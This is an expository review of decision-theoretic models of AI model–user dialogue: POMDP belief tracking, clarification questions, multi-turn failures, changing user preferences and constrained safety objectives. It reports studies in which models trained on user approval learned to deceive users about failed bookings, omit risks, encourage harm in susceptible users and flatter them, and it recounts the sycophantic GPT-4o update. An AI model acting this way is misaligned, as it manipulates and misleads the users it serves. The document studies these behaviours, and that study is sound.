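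Developers of telephone systems turned to POMDPs because speech recognisers make mistakes. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) puts word error rates at 15% to 30% in places such as cars and public spaces. A conventional system acts on one interpretation of the call, while a POMDP system keeps several.

Suppose a caller is equally likely to want Thai or Turkish food. The recogniser returns "Thai" 60% of the time when the caller says "Thai" and 30% of the time when the caller says "Turkish". After one "Thai" result, the system's belief that the caller wants Thai food rises from 50% to 67%, and after a second it reaches 80%. A single error therefore has a limited effect, and a caller who repeats a request is usually understood eventually.

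Jason Williams and Steve Young described such a model in 2007. Its hidden state consists of the caller's goal, what the caller really said last, and the relevant history of the call. Even a moderately sized system can have more than $10^{10}$ states, so nobody can write out the transition probabilities, let alone compute the update exactly. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, recalls that POMDPs had proved useful on "toy" systems but that applying them directly to real ones caused problems.

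Developers found two ways around the problem. In *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management*, Young, Schatzmann and colleagues group together goals that nothing in the call has yet distinguished. When the recogniser returns "Thai", the program splits the group into Thai restaurants and everything else. It tracks only the most likely groups and drops or merges the rest. Other systems track separate probabilities for venue type, food and area, and ignore most of the connections between them.

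Both methods depend on a list that a designer has written in advance. A designer can write one for a tourist guide because the guide's database contains only certain kinds of venue. Most systems of the first type also assume that the caller's goal stays the same during the call. A chat assistant reads typed text and rarely gets the words wrong, but no database limits what its users may want or which of their circumstances may matter.

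### What a question is worth

Modeling the fasting question requires only two user types. In an example with invented figures, 95% of the people who ask are healthy and 5% take insulin. A direct, reassuring answer is worth 1 to a healthy user and −40 to one who takes insulin. Refusing is worth 0. Asking about medication first reduces the reward by 0.1 but lets the assistant give each user the right advice, which is worth 1.

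| Response | Healthy user | User on insulin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | −40 | −1.05 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask about medication, then advise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Answering directly is the best response for 95% of users, but it has the lowest average value across all users. If the assistant assigns probability $b$ to the user taking insulin, answering directly has an expected value of $1 - 41b$, so it beats refusing only when $b$ is below about 2.4%.

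This assumes that everyone on insulin says so. If they disclose it with probability $q$, the others receive the reassuring answer after all, and asking is worth:

$$0.95 + 0.05\,[\,q - 40(1-q)\,] - 0.1 = -1.15 + 2.05q$$

Asking is better than refusing when $q$ exceeds about 0.56. At $q = 0.8$, asking has a value of 0.49, and a user who reports no medication still has a 1.0% chance ($0.01/0.96$) of taking insulin, which is low enough for a direct answer. In this model, $q$ is a fixed property of users, whereas in an assistance game the user is a second player who chooses what to reveal.

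Chat logs don't provide the numbers for this calculation, because users who take insulin and don't mention it look exactly like healthy users. Suppose the assistant always asks, and 4% of users mention insulin. If 4% take it and all of them say so, asking is worth 0.9. If 5% take it and 80% of them say so, asking is worth 0.49. If 8% take it and half of them say so, asking is worth −0.74. All three cases produce the same logs, so the logs can't show whether the assistant should ask or refuse.

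An assistant could also answer without asking, by saying that a short fast is usually safe for healthy adults but that anyone on insulin should see a doctor first. If a share $h$ of insulin users heed the warning, this answer is worth $-1.05 + 2.05h$, minus a penalty for the extra words. It is better than asking a question if the penalty is less than 0.1 and people are at least as likely to heed a warning as to answer a question.

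Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained an assistant to choose among these options. Its reward is the accuracy of the final answer, minus a penalty $\alpha$ for each question and a penalty $\beta$ for each word, and it receives both values with each query. The assistant should ask a question when doing so would raise expected accuracy by more than $\alpha$. It should cover several interpretations when doing so would raise expected accuracy by more than $\beta m$, where $m$ is the number of words added. The trained model adjusted to the penalties, including values absent from its training, while models that had only been told the rule did not, even when they reasoned step by step first.

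The training questions came with lists of interpretations. A question about how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, for example, could refer to the men's or the women's team. Berant and colleagues treated the listed interpretations as equally likely, which is reasonable for basketball. For the fasting question, it would mean assuming that half the people who ask take insulin. Asking would then be better than refusing only if more than 96% of insulin users disclosed it, so an assistant that assumed this would refuse many people when it should ask about insulin first.

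The penalty for each question also matters because models differ in how many they ask. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) had language models question a person whose goal differed from what a robot had assumed. Mistral asked six questions on average, Qwen four and Gemma two. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, six questions would cancel most of the benefit in the fasting example.

### Raters have hidden states too

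If raters compare the three responses while imagining a healthy reader, they will rank the direct answer first, because to that reader it is worth 1, while asking is worth 0.9 and refusing 0. An assistant trained with a reward model fitted to their choices then learns to give the direct answer, even though it is worth −1.05 on average.

*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti et al., 2024) gives the rater a similar hidden state. While reading a response, the rater may be amused or frustrated, or may lose confidence that the text is leading to anything useful, and this affects the feedback. At step $h$, the text so far $s_h$ and the next token $a_h$ are visible, but the reward $r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h)$ also depends on the rater's internal state $u_h$. The visible text follows Markov transitions, but the internal state may depend on everything the rater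 has read and felt so far, so the model is not an ordinary POMDP.

Nobody observes $u_h$, so no algorithm can learn how it develops. Kausik and colleagues prove that a policy based only on the text does not need to know. Write $g_h(\tau)$ for the distribution of internal states given the visible history $\tau$. Then:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{u \sim g_h(\tau)}\, r_h(s_h, u, a_h)\Big]$$

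Only the average over hidden states matters. In the fasting example, $u_h$ could be the reader the rater has in mind. The theorem then justifies learning the raters' average satisfaction, but it doesn't guarantee that the readers they imagine resemble the people who will use the assistant.

The theory also gives a better guarantee on learning speed than treating the entire history as the state. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the usual bound on reward lost during learning contains a term that grows roughly like $(SA)^H$. For 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, that is about $10^{34}$. Kausik and colleagues replace this term with a polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$, plus a term for the complexity of the reward. This helps for a robot with a few positions, but in their own language example the state is the text so far. $S$ is then enormous, and the benefit depends on an extension that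 generalises across similar states.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A model that handled hidden goals well would benefit from every message that narrowed them down. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by cutting complete instructions into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. In the cut-up version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The user then gives the numbers, at most one piece per turn, in whatever order suits the conversation.

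GPT-4o-mini played the user. The 600 instructions covered programming, database queries, calls to software tools, arithmetic, captions for tables and summaries of long documents. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each of three conditions, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. The models could try an answer at every turn, and for tasks with a right answer, the conversation ended as soon as they gave it.

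Models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. When the pieces were listed in a single message, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so splitting the instructions had lost little information. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others.

Laban and colleagues measured a model's aptitude by the 90th percentile of its scores on the same instruction, and its unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The same model with the same instruction typically scored about 50 points higher in a good run than in a bad one. The gap was still about 30 points after deliberate randomness was removed from both the assistant and the simulated user.

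Repeating the information helped only partly. The scores below are for the four tasks with a definite right answer.

| How the user gives the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
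| One piece per turn, then all pieces again in a last message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contains every piece, just as in the second row, yet GPT-4o scores 14 points lower. The difference must come from the conversation before that message, which includes the model's own attempts. Laban and colleagues found that models answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions, build on their own wrong answers and neglect the middle turns. They also found that longer responses tend to introduce more assumptions.

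The simulated user always supplies everything needed by the end and rarely behaves unexpectedly, so Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse. But few people give their instructions in so many small pieces. To test whether the number of pieces mattered, they split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when an instruction was split into only two.

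### The dispute over the cause

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame the way users express themselves. They write the probability of a response $R$ to a conversation $C$ as a sum over possible intents $I$:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_I P(R \mid I)\, P(I \mid C)$$

A model may be very good at the first factor, carrying out a known intent, and still fail because it gets the second wrong. When users leave things out, it assumes they want what an average user would. Liu and colleagues consider this early guess rational, since training rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasive replies. They conclude that larger models and better training cannot solve the problem on their own, because the missing information "is simply absent" from the conversation.

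Liu and colleagues' remedy is a second language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the assistant answers. To guide the rewriting, another model compares failed conversations with successful single-message versions, using five instructions per task, and writes general rules. Liu and colleagues tested newer models on the same four tasks, with the pieces of each request in a more logical order.

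| Model | One complete instruction | One piece per turn | One piece per turn, with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The problem therefore persisted in models newer than any in the original study. But the success of the rewriting counts against the proposed cause. The rewriting model receives the same conversation as the assistant, so if the user's requirements were missing, it could not supply them. Liu and colleagues themselves note that the assistant usually has the facts and fails to apply them. One rule their system produced is to collect the details the user gave and ignore the assistant's replies. This rule corrects the habit Laban and colleagues described and has little to do with how a particular user talks.

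In a POMDP, if the goal is fixed and each message is separate evidence about it, the order of the messages doesn't affect an exact belief, because the update multiplies the same probabilities. By the last turn of these tests, the assistant has all the evidence. An assistant that scores 91 with a list and 59 with the same facts spread over several turns is therefore updating badly. In the fasting conversation, by contrast, a user who never mentions insulin has left out the decisive fact, and Liu and colleagues' limit applies in full.

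Later results also suggest that training can correct the habit the benchmark measures. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), a model learns to hold back during the early turns and to answer the last turn as it would have answered the complete instruction. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on the cut-up tasks from 44.7% to 71.7%. The score reached 70.1% when the model wrote its own examples of holding back, almost as high as with examples from GPT-4o-mini. *MAIGO* (2026) trains models on a similar principle, using cleaned-up conversation histories as the reference.

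Holding back has no penalty in this benchmark because the simulated user always continues. A real user may want a provisional answer or may leave. The assistant also needs to know when it has enough information, which is hard to define. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) labels each point in a conversation as answerable or not, according to whether the user has revealed a required set of facts. Eight people checked the labels and found that some required facts only confirmed what anyone would have assumed. After repairs, 423 of 504 conversations remained. Whether information is missing depends on which assumptions are safe, and for the fasting question it is natural but dangerous to assume that the user is healthy.

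### Training with a hidden goal

Recent training methods treat the user's goal as a hidden state but do not compute a belief about it. The assistant responds to the transcript, and a simulator that is given the goal generates the user's replies. In *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (ITPO), the goal is a complete maths problem, a target document or a patient's profile. The only true reward comes at the end of the conversation and measures, for example, whether the assistant solved the full problem or how closely its draft matches the target.

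ITPO spreads that reward over the conversation. It trains a second language model so that its log-ratios to a reference model, added up over all the assistant's tokens, predict the outcome. The sum within response $k$ is that response's score $\mathcal{R}_k$. One version of the method then gives each response a share of the final reward:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{\mathcal{R}_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{\mathcal{R}_j/\eta}}$$

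With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and $\eta = 1$, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. A small $\eta$ gives nearly all the reward to the best-scoring response, and a large $\eta$ divides it almost equally.

In one tutoring conversation, the response that resolved an ambiguity at the start scored highest from the twentieth training step onwards, while scores for single tokens kept fluctuating. So an early question can earn credit for a success several turns later. Across the three tasks, training with these rewards worked better than giving every token the final reward or having a language model judge each turn. The shares always add up to the true reward, but a response can gain a larger share without improving the outcome.

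*IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that spend about half an hour researching a report. A wrong guess about what the user wants wastes all that time, while asking questions first takes much less. For example, someone who asks for a report on research agents may be a product manager who cares only about commercial ones. The hidden state is the user's complete intent, which stays fixed throughout the dialogue.

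Luo and colleagues obtain such intents by removing explicit requirements from detailed requests and adding preferences derived from the rubrics for grading reports. They use a graph to record which questions make sense only after others, and follow different paths through it to turn 50 examples into 371 sequences of intents and 2,347 dialogue turns. The agent first trains on these dialogues, then talks to a simulated user who answers from a list of these intents. Its reward is higher the closer its question is in meaning to an intent on the list, and it is penalized for repetitive or irrelevant questions.

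The trained agent uncovered more of the listed intents and led to better reports than the question-asking modules of commercial research agents. The advantage was larger when a more capable agent did the research. But some of the simulated user's intents come from the rubrics used to grade the reports, so the agent learns to ask about what graders look for. A question about anything not on the list earns a penalty, even if a real user would have welcomed it.

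Similarity in meaning also differs from the value of information in the fasting example, where a question is worth asking only if some answer would change the advice. Luo and colleagues' reward has no term for the value of information, so a question about the preferred length of a report can receive as much reward as one whose answer would change the report's entire subject.

Both methods assume that the goal exists before the conversation and that somebody can write it down. This is plainly true for a maths problem but only approximately true for a report, where the quality of the approximation depends on who wrote the list.

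### Users who do not yet know what they want

Many people start writing with only a rough idea of what they want. *Conversations in Space* (2026), reviewing research on how people use language models, describes users who form and revise their intent while they prompt. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants an essay with "maybe a unique tone" but doesn't know which tone when asked. An intimate draft feels like too much, and a cooler one feels too distant. The user realises only after seeing both that the essay should be personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

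In terms of the earlier calculation, a question to this user has a cost and no benefit, because the user has nothing to disclose. Showing a draft works better. Kim and colleagues model the user's wishes as a tree that runs from broad to specific, such as an animal, then a pet, then a cat. The user can talk only about the wishes discovered so far, $I_t$. A response adds to them if it names or shows one of the next possible refinements $\mathcal{R}(I_t)$:

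$$I_{t+1} = I_t \cup \{\, i \in \mathcal{R}(I_t) : \text{the response names or shows } i \,\}$$

Asking "What type of pet?" achieves nothing when the user does not yet know what they want, but a story about a cat may help them recognise it. The assistant receives a reward of 1 for each such discovery, minus a penalty for long responses.

Eight-billion-parameter models trained on this reward discovered more of the simulated users' wishes in most settings. In creative writing, Qwen3 scored 39.0% with a suitable prompt and 45.2% with training. Llama 3.1 did not improve in technical writing. Telling Llama to help users discover their intent, without training it, lowered its score for drawings from 45.6% to 40.0% because it asked questions the users could not answer.

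Seventy-five people then each wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the prompted one. With about 25 people per group, the difference between the trained and original models is roughly one person. The trained model's users also reached high satisfaction earlier.

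A POMDP can easily represent this user. The hidden state consists of the tree and the part of it that the user has discovered. The assistant's responses change how much the user has discovered, but the tree never changes, so the assistant can still hold a belief about a fixed fact. Kim and colleagues built each tree by having a language model list the features of an existing story, article or drawing and then generalise them. Their simulated user therefore wants a finished work from the start and only has to recognise it.

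Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some people may instead construct their intent during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over the result. They checked the 75 human conversations and found that the user truly reversed a preference in only four. This low count supports their assumption that users make their wishes more specific without abandoning them. It is weaker evidence that users had those wishes before the conversation, because someone who had no earlier wish and adopted the first good suggestion would not reverse a preference either.

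An experiment could separate the two cases by showing similar users the same options in random order. If users end up wanting whichever style they saw first, restrained or comic, a tree fixed in advance does not describe them. A modeller could keep the POMDP by letting the assistant's response create the goal, as one more random transition. The model would then fit whatever users did, but its reward would need a rule for which goal counts. If the model rewarded the assistant for satisfying the final goal, the assistant would do best by leading users to want whatever was easiest to write.

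## Users whose preferences change during the conversation

An MDP has a fixed reward function. A thermostat can change the temperature of a room, but not which temperatures earn a reward. If the people in the room get used to 66°F, the thermostat still heats it to 70°F.

The assumption that the reward function is fixed holds during a single run of RLHF, because the reward model is already trained and the assistant's responses don't change how it scores. But developers use the reward model as a stand-in for people's judgments, and an answer that informs, reassures or flatters users may change how they judge the next one. If developers then train on users' ratings, the assistant's earlier responses have helped to shape its reward.

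Some of this influence is welcome. A user who learns that fasting on insulin is dangerous will value a reassuring answer less. Other influence is harmful, and careful reasoning does not always protect the user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who follows the rules of probability exactly but does not suspect that the chatbot is sycophantic, or tends to say what the user wants to hear. The more often the chatbot did this, the more often the user spiralled into a false belief.

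### A reward function that can move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the MDP to cover such cases. Their dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) adds a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything in the person that affects how they evaluate an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, and an action can change both the outside world and the person:

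$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Unlike a hidden but fixed intent, $\theta$ can change during the conversation, and $R_\theta$ also applies to actions the assistant takes after the change. For example, someone can object today to being flattered next month, even if they would enjoy it by then.

If a person would judge the same policy best in every cognitive state they could reach, the choice of policy is clear. When no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first one is worth −100 to him but turns him into a believer, and each later one is worth 100. Before he becomes a believer, Bob wants the system never to show him any, but afterwards he wants it always to do so.

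They then give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge, but once she has energy she is glad of it and wants more nudges. Many people would side with the unconverted Bob and the energetic Diana. Since the two problems are mathematically identical, no rule based only on the states, transitions and rewards can produce both judgments.

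### Ten turns of flattery

Suppose a user shows an assistant a draft and rates each response. At first the user gives candid answers 1.0 and flattering ones 0.8. After three flattering turns, the user gives candid answers 0.5 and flattering ones 1.5. Candour leaves the ratings as they are. These are the totals for a ten-turn conversation:

| Ratings used | Constant flattery | Constant candour |
|---|---|---|
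| The user's ratings at each moment | 3 × 0.8 + 7 × 1.5 = 12.9 | 10 |
| The first ratings, for every turn | 8 | 10 |
| The changed ratings, for every turn | 15 | 5 |

The model does not determine which row is right. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose and find a weakness in each. The third column below applies these objectives to this example, assuming that the user's ratings would not have changed without the assistant.

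| Objective | What counts | Choice in the example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's ratings at each moment | Flattery | Often rewards influence the person did not want |
| Final reward | The ratings the person ends up with, applied to every step | Flattery, by 15 to 10 | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The ratings at the start | Candour | Locks in early views and can leave the person unhappy later |
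| Natural shifts reward | The ratings the person would have had without the system | Candour | Gives up on improving the person's views beyond their natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ratings at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Candour | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The present step alone | Candour, for a user who has not yet changed | Can still reward influence, and makes the system less capable |
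| Privileged reward | One set of ratings that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Requires a value judgment |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable set of ratings must find the system at least as good as inaction | Permits both | Often permits only inaction |

The final-reward score for candour is 10, not 5, because a user who hears only candid answers never acquires the changed ratings.

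Initial reward is unsafe even though it gives the assistant nothing to gain from new preferences. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his first wish talks him into becoming a poet and then keeps him in that life, although he now rates every step at −10.

The length of the conversation matters too. By the ratings given at the time, candour scores higher over four turns, 4 to 3.9, but flattery scores higher over five, 5.4 to 5. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for problems with one irreversible change of preferences. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, causing the change earns more real-time reward once the horizon is long enough. A system that looked only one step ahead would avoid this problem, but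 it would choose clickbait for the immediate reward because it couldn't account for the later loss of the user's trust.

ParetoUD, one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals, also excludes any policy if another permitted policy scores higher by one set of ratings and no lower by any other. In the flattery example, the result depends on what counts as inaction. If inaction means silence, worth 0, then flattery, candour and every mixture of them pass, because each flattering turn scores 0.2 lower than a candid one by the first ratings and 1 higher by the changed ones. If inaction means an assistant that is always candid, only constant candour passes.

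According to Carroll and colleagues, standard RLHF resembles two of these objectives. It resembles the myopic objective because training ignores later turns. It also resembles the final-reward objective because raters judge a response after reading it, when any flattery or false confidence has already affected them.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from users' approval. They started with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its responses. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the cycle. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation. The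 experiments had 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

In one setting, a user asked for a booking and the tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to report a success or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, and the model learned to leave out the risks. It also learned to encourage violence and drug use in therapy-like conversations, and to agree with extreme political views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

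Few real therapy users would reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The background descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while those of the other users suggested independence. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still treated the two groups differently when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

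This is mathematically unsurprising because a policy chooses a response for each transcript separately. It can therefore encourage susceptible users without lowering its score with others, provided the text shows which users are susceptible. If susceptible users are rarer, the model has fewer chances to learn about them, but the highest-scoring response to them stays the same.

Countermeasures only partly worked. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then steered users away from booking. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% of users susceptible scored about the same as before training.

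These experiments are better evidence of targeting than of changing preferences. In the therapy setting, each user had a fixed way of rating, and each conversation lasted one response. The smoking setting includes ratings that depend on what the assistant talked the user into, but Williams and colleagues call its design unrealistic. They had no real users, and their attempts to train over as many as ten steps were unstable.

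### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar but milder happened with real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update the company released on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One of several changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

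The new model did well in automated evaluations, and a small group of users liked it in a trial. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' response. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, the company said that the developers had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to the way people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

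OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it released the changes together, so the thumbs data's contribution is uncertain. The episode also does not show that anyone's preferences changed, since the trial users liked the model from the start. If people's first ratings already favour flattery, an objective based on those ratings does not protect against it.

### What happens to real users

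*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often conversations carry this risk. The study used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 by whether they could distort the user's beliefs, or whether the user handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the assistant. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

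They also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average when users had acted on the assistant's words in ways that did not fit their own values, and these users often said they regretted doing so. A user who now believes a false story has no reason to mark the conversation down for it, so the rating is affected by the influence it is supposed to measure. However, people who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different response.

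Developers' reward models are less biased than the raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite problematic behaviour, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best. Picking from a larger number of responses did not change the share of problematic ones much.

Users also influence the assistant. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's view and 9% when they did not. Anthropic trained newer models on invented relationship scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, although other changes may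 have contributed. Anthropic notes that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

The worst cases are long conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy. The researchers selected these people because of the harm, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common such spirals are.

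To show that conversation changes preferences, researchers have to measure them before and after, or randomly assign people to conversations. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then had a five-minute chat with one or the other, chosen at random. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, including those who had wanted a person. In a separate 28-day study with 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal.

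In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the flattery example. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, with which they discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks, or to a group without an AI. People generally preferred to take problems to friends and family, but this preference was slightly weaker in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its social life (5.51 against 5.70).

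Ratings of the conversations changed less than in the example. People felt more understood by the sycophantic AI as the weeks passed, but they did not find it increasingly helpful. In another of the studies, 500 people briefly tried all three styles, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, so much of the appeal of flattery seems to be immediate. The clearer change is in whom people want to turn to for advice, which a rating of a single response does not measure.

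### Putting the preferences into the state

A modeller can answer these objections well by adding the user's cognitive state $\theta$ to the MDP's state, like the radiator's temperature in the thermostat example. The reward $R(s, \theta, a)$ is then a single fixed function, and the transition probabilities describe how the assistant's words change $\theta$.

In the flattery example, the state only has to include the number of flattering turns so far, which can be counted from the transcript. A fixed reward function on transcripts can therefore predict every rating correctly by assigning 0.8 to each of the first three flattering answers and 1.5 to each later one. With real users, someone would have to learn from data how $\theta$ changes, and a user simulator would need preferences that change the way people's do.

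An agent that maximises this reward flatters the user constantly, because that policy earns the most points, 12.9. Predicting the user more accurately helps the agent find this policy more reliably rather than making it candid. The modeller chose the real-time objective by using the rating of each moment as the reward. A developer who trains on thumbs-up ratings over whole conversations makes much the same choice, perhaps without noticing.

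Carroll and colleagues prove that the other objectives fit into an MDP equally well. The state is the complete history, including every past $\theta$, and the reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the score the designer's objective gives that history. This produces an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward and the same best policies. The construction works for any way of scoring histories, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. The assumption of a fixed reward is false of the user's ratings when the state leaves out $\theta$, but this construction makes it true by definition.

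More data would not settle the choice either. The user's ratings of every answer, both before and after the change, would only reproduce the table of totals. A survey a month later would only add the user's opinion at that time, and their preferences may have changed again by then.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose judging the preference change itself. They describe preferences in layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, and ask whether a change is coherent, based on sound information, free of manipulation and approved by the person on reflection. If a user came to enjoy flattery more with every turn but still valued honest criticism, this test would count against the flattery. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot directly express this judgment, because its reward functions evaluate actions and outcomes but not the change from one $\theta$ to another.

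Even explicit statements from the user may not settle what the assistant should do. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. She said exactly what she wanted both times, but the assistant still needs a rule for which request to follow.

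## Safety written as a constraint, and constraints learned from examples

If an assistant maximises a single reward, a large enough gain in helpfulness can make up for any harm. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two apart. It adds to the usual MDP a cost function $c$, which gives the harm of an action in a state, and a budget $b$ for the expected total cost. (There can be several costs, each with its own budget.) The agent looks for the best policy that stays within budget:

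$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b$$

Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected reward and $J_C(\pi)$ for the expected cost. The usual solution method introduces a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price on each unit of cost:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - b\big)$$

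While the policy is over budget, the algorithm raises the price. When the policy is under budget, it lowers the price again.

Suppose an assistant can give a detailed answer with a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, or a cautious one with a reward of 6 and no cost, and its average cost must not exceed 1. The best policy gives the detailed answer a quarter of the time, for an average reward of 7 and an average cost of 1. Now suppose the limit is replaced by a penalty that subtracts the cost, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the reward. With a weight of 1, both answers score 6, so every mixture of them does equally well. With a lower weight, the assistant would always give the detailed answer, and with a higher weight, it would always give the cautious one. No fixed weight therefore makes the one-quarter mixture the only best policy.

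The budget in this example also allows one user in four to receive an answer with four times the budgeted cost. That may be reasonable for a factory's emissions over a year, but it is harder to justify when each high-cost answer affects a different person.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) combined the CMDP with reinforcement learning from human feedback. An annotator checks each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm, and labels it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. The annotator then compares two answers to the same question, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A thorough answer to a criminal's question can be judged more helpful than the other answer but also more harmful.

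Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the annotators more consistent. They agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference.

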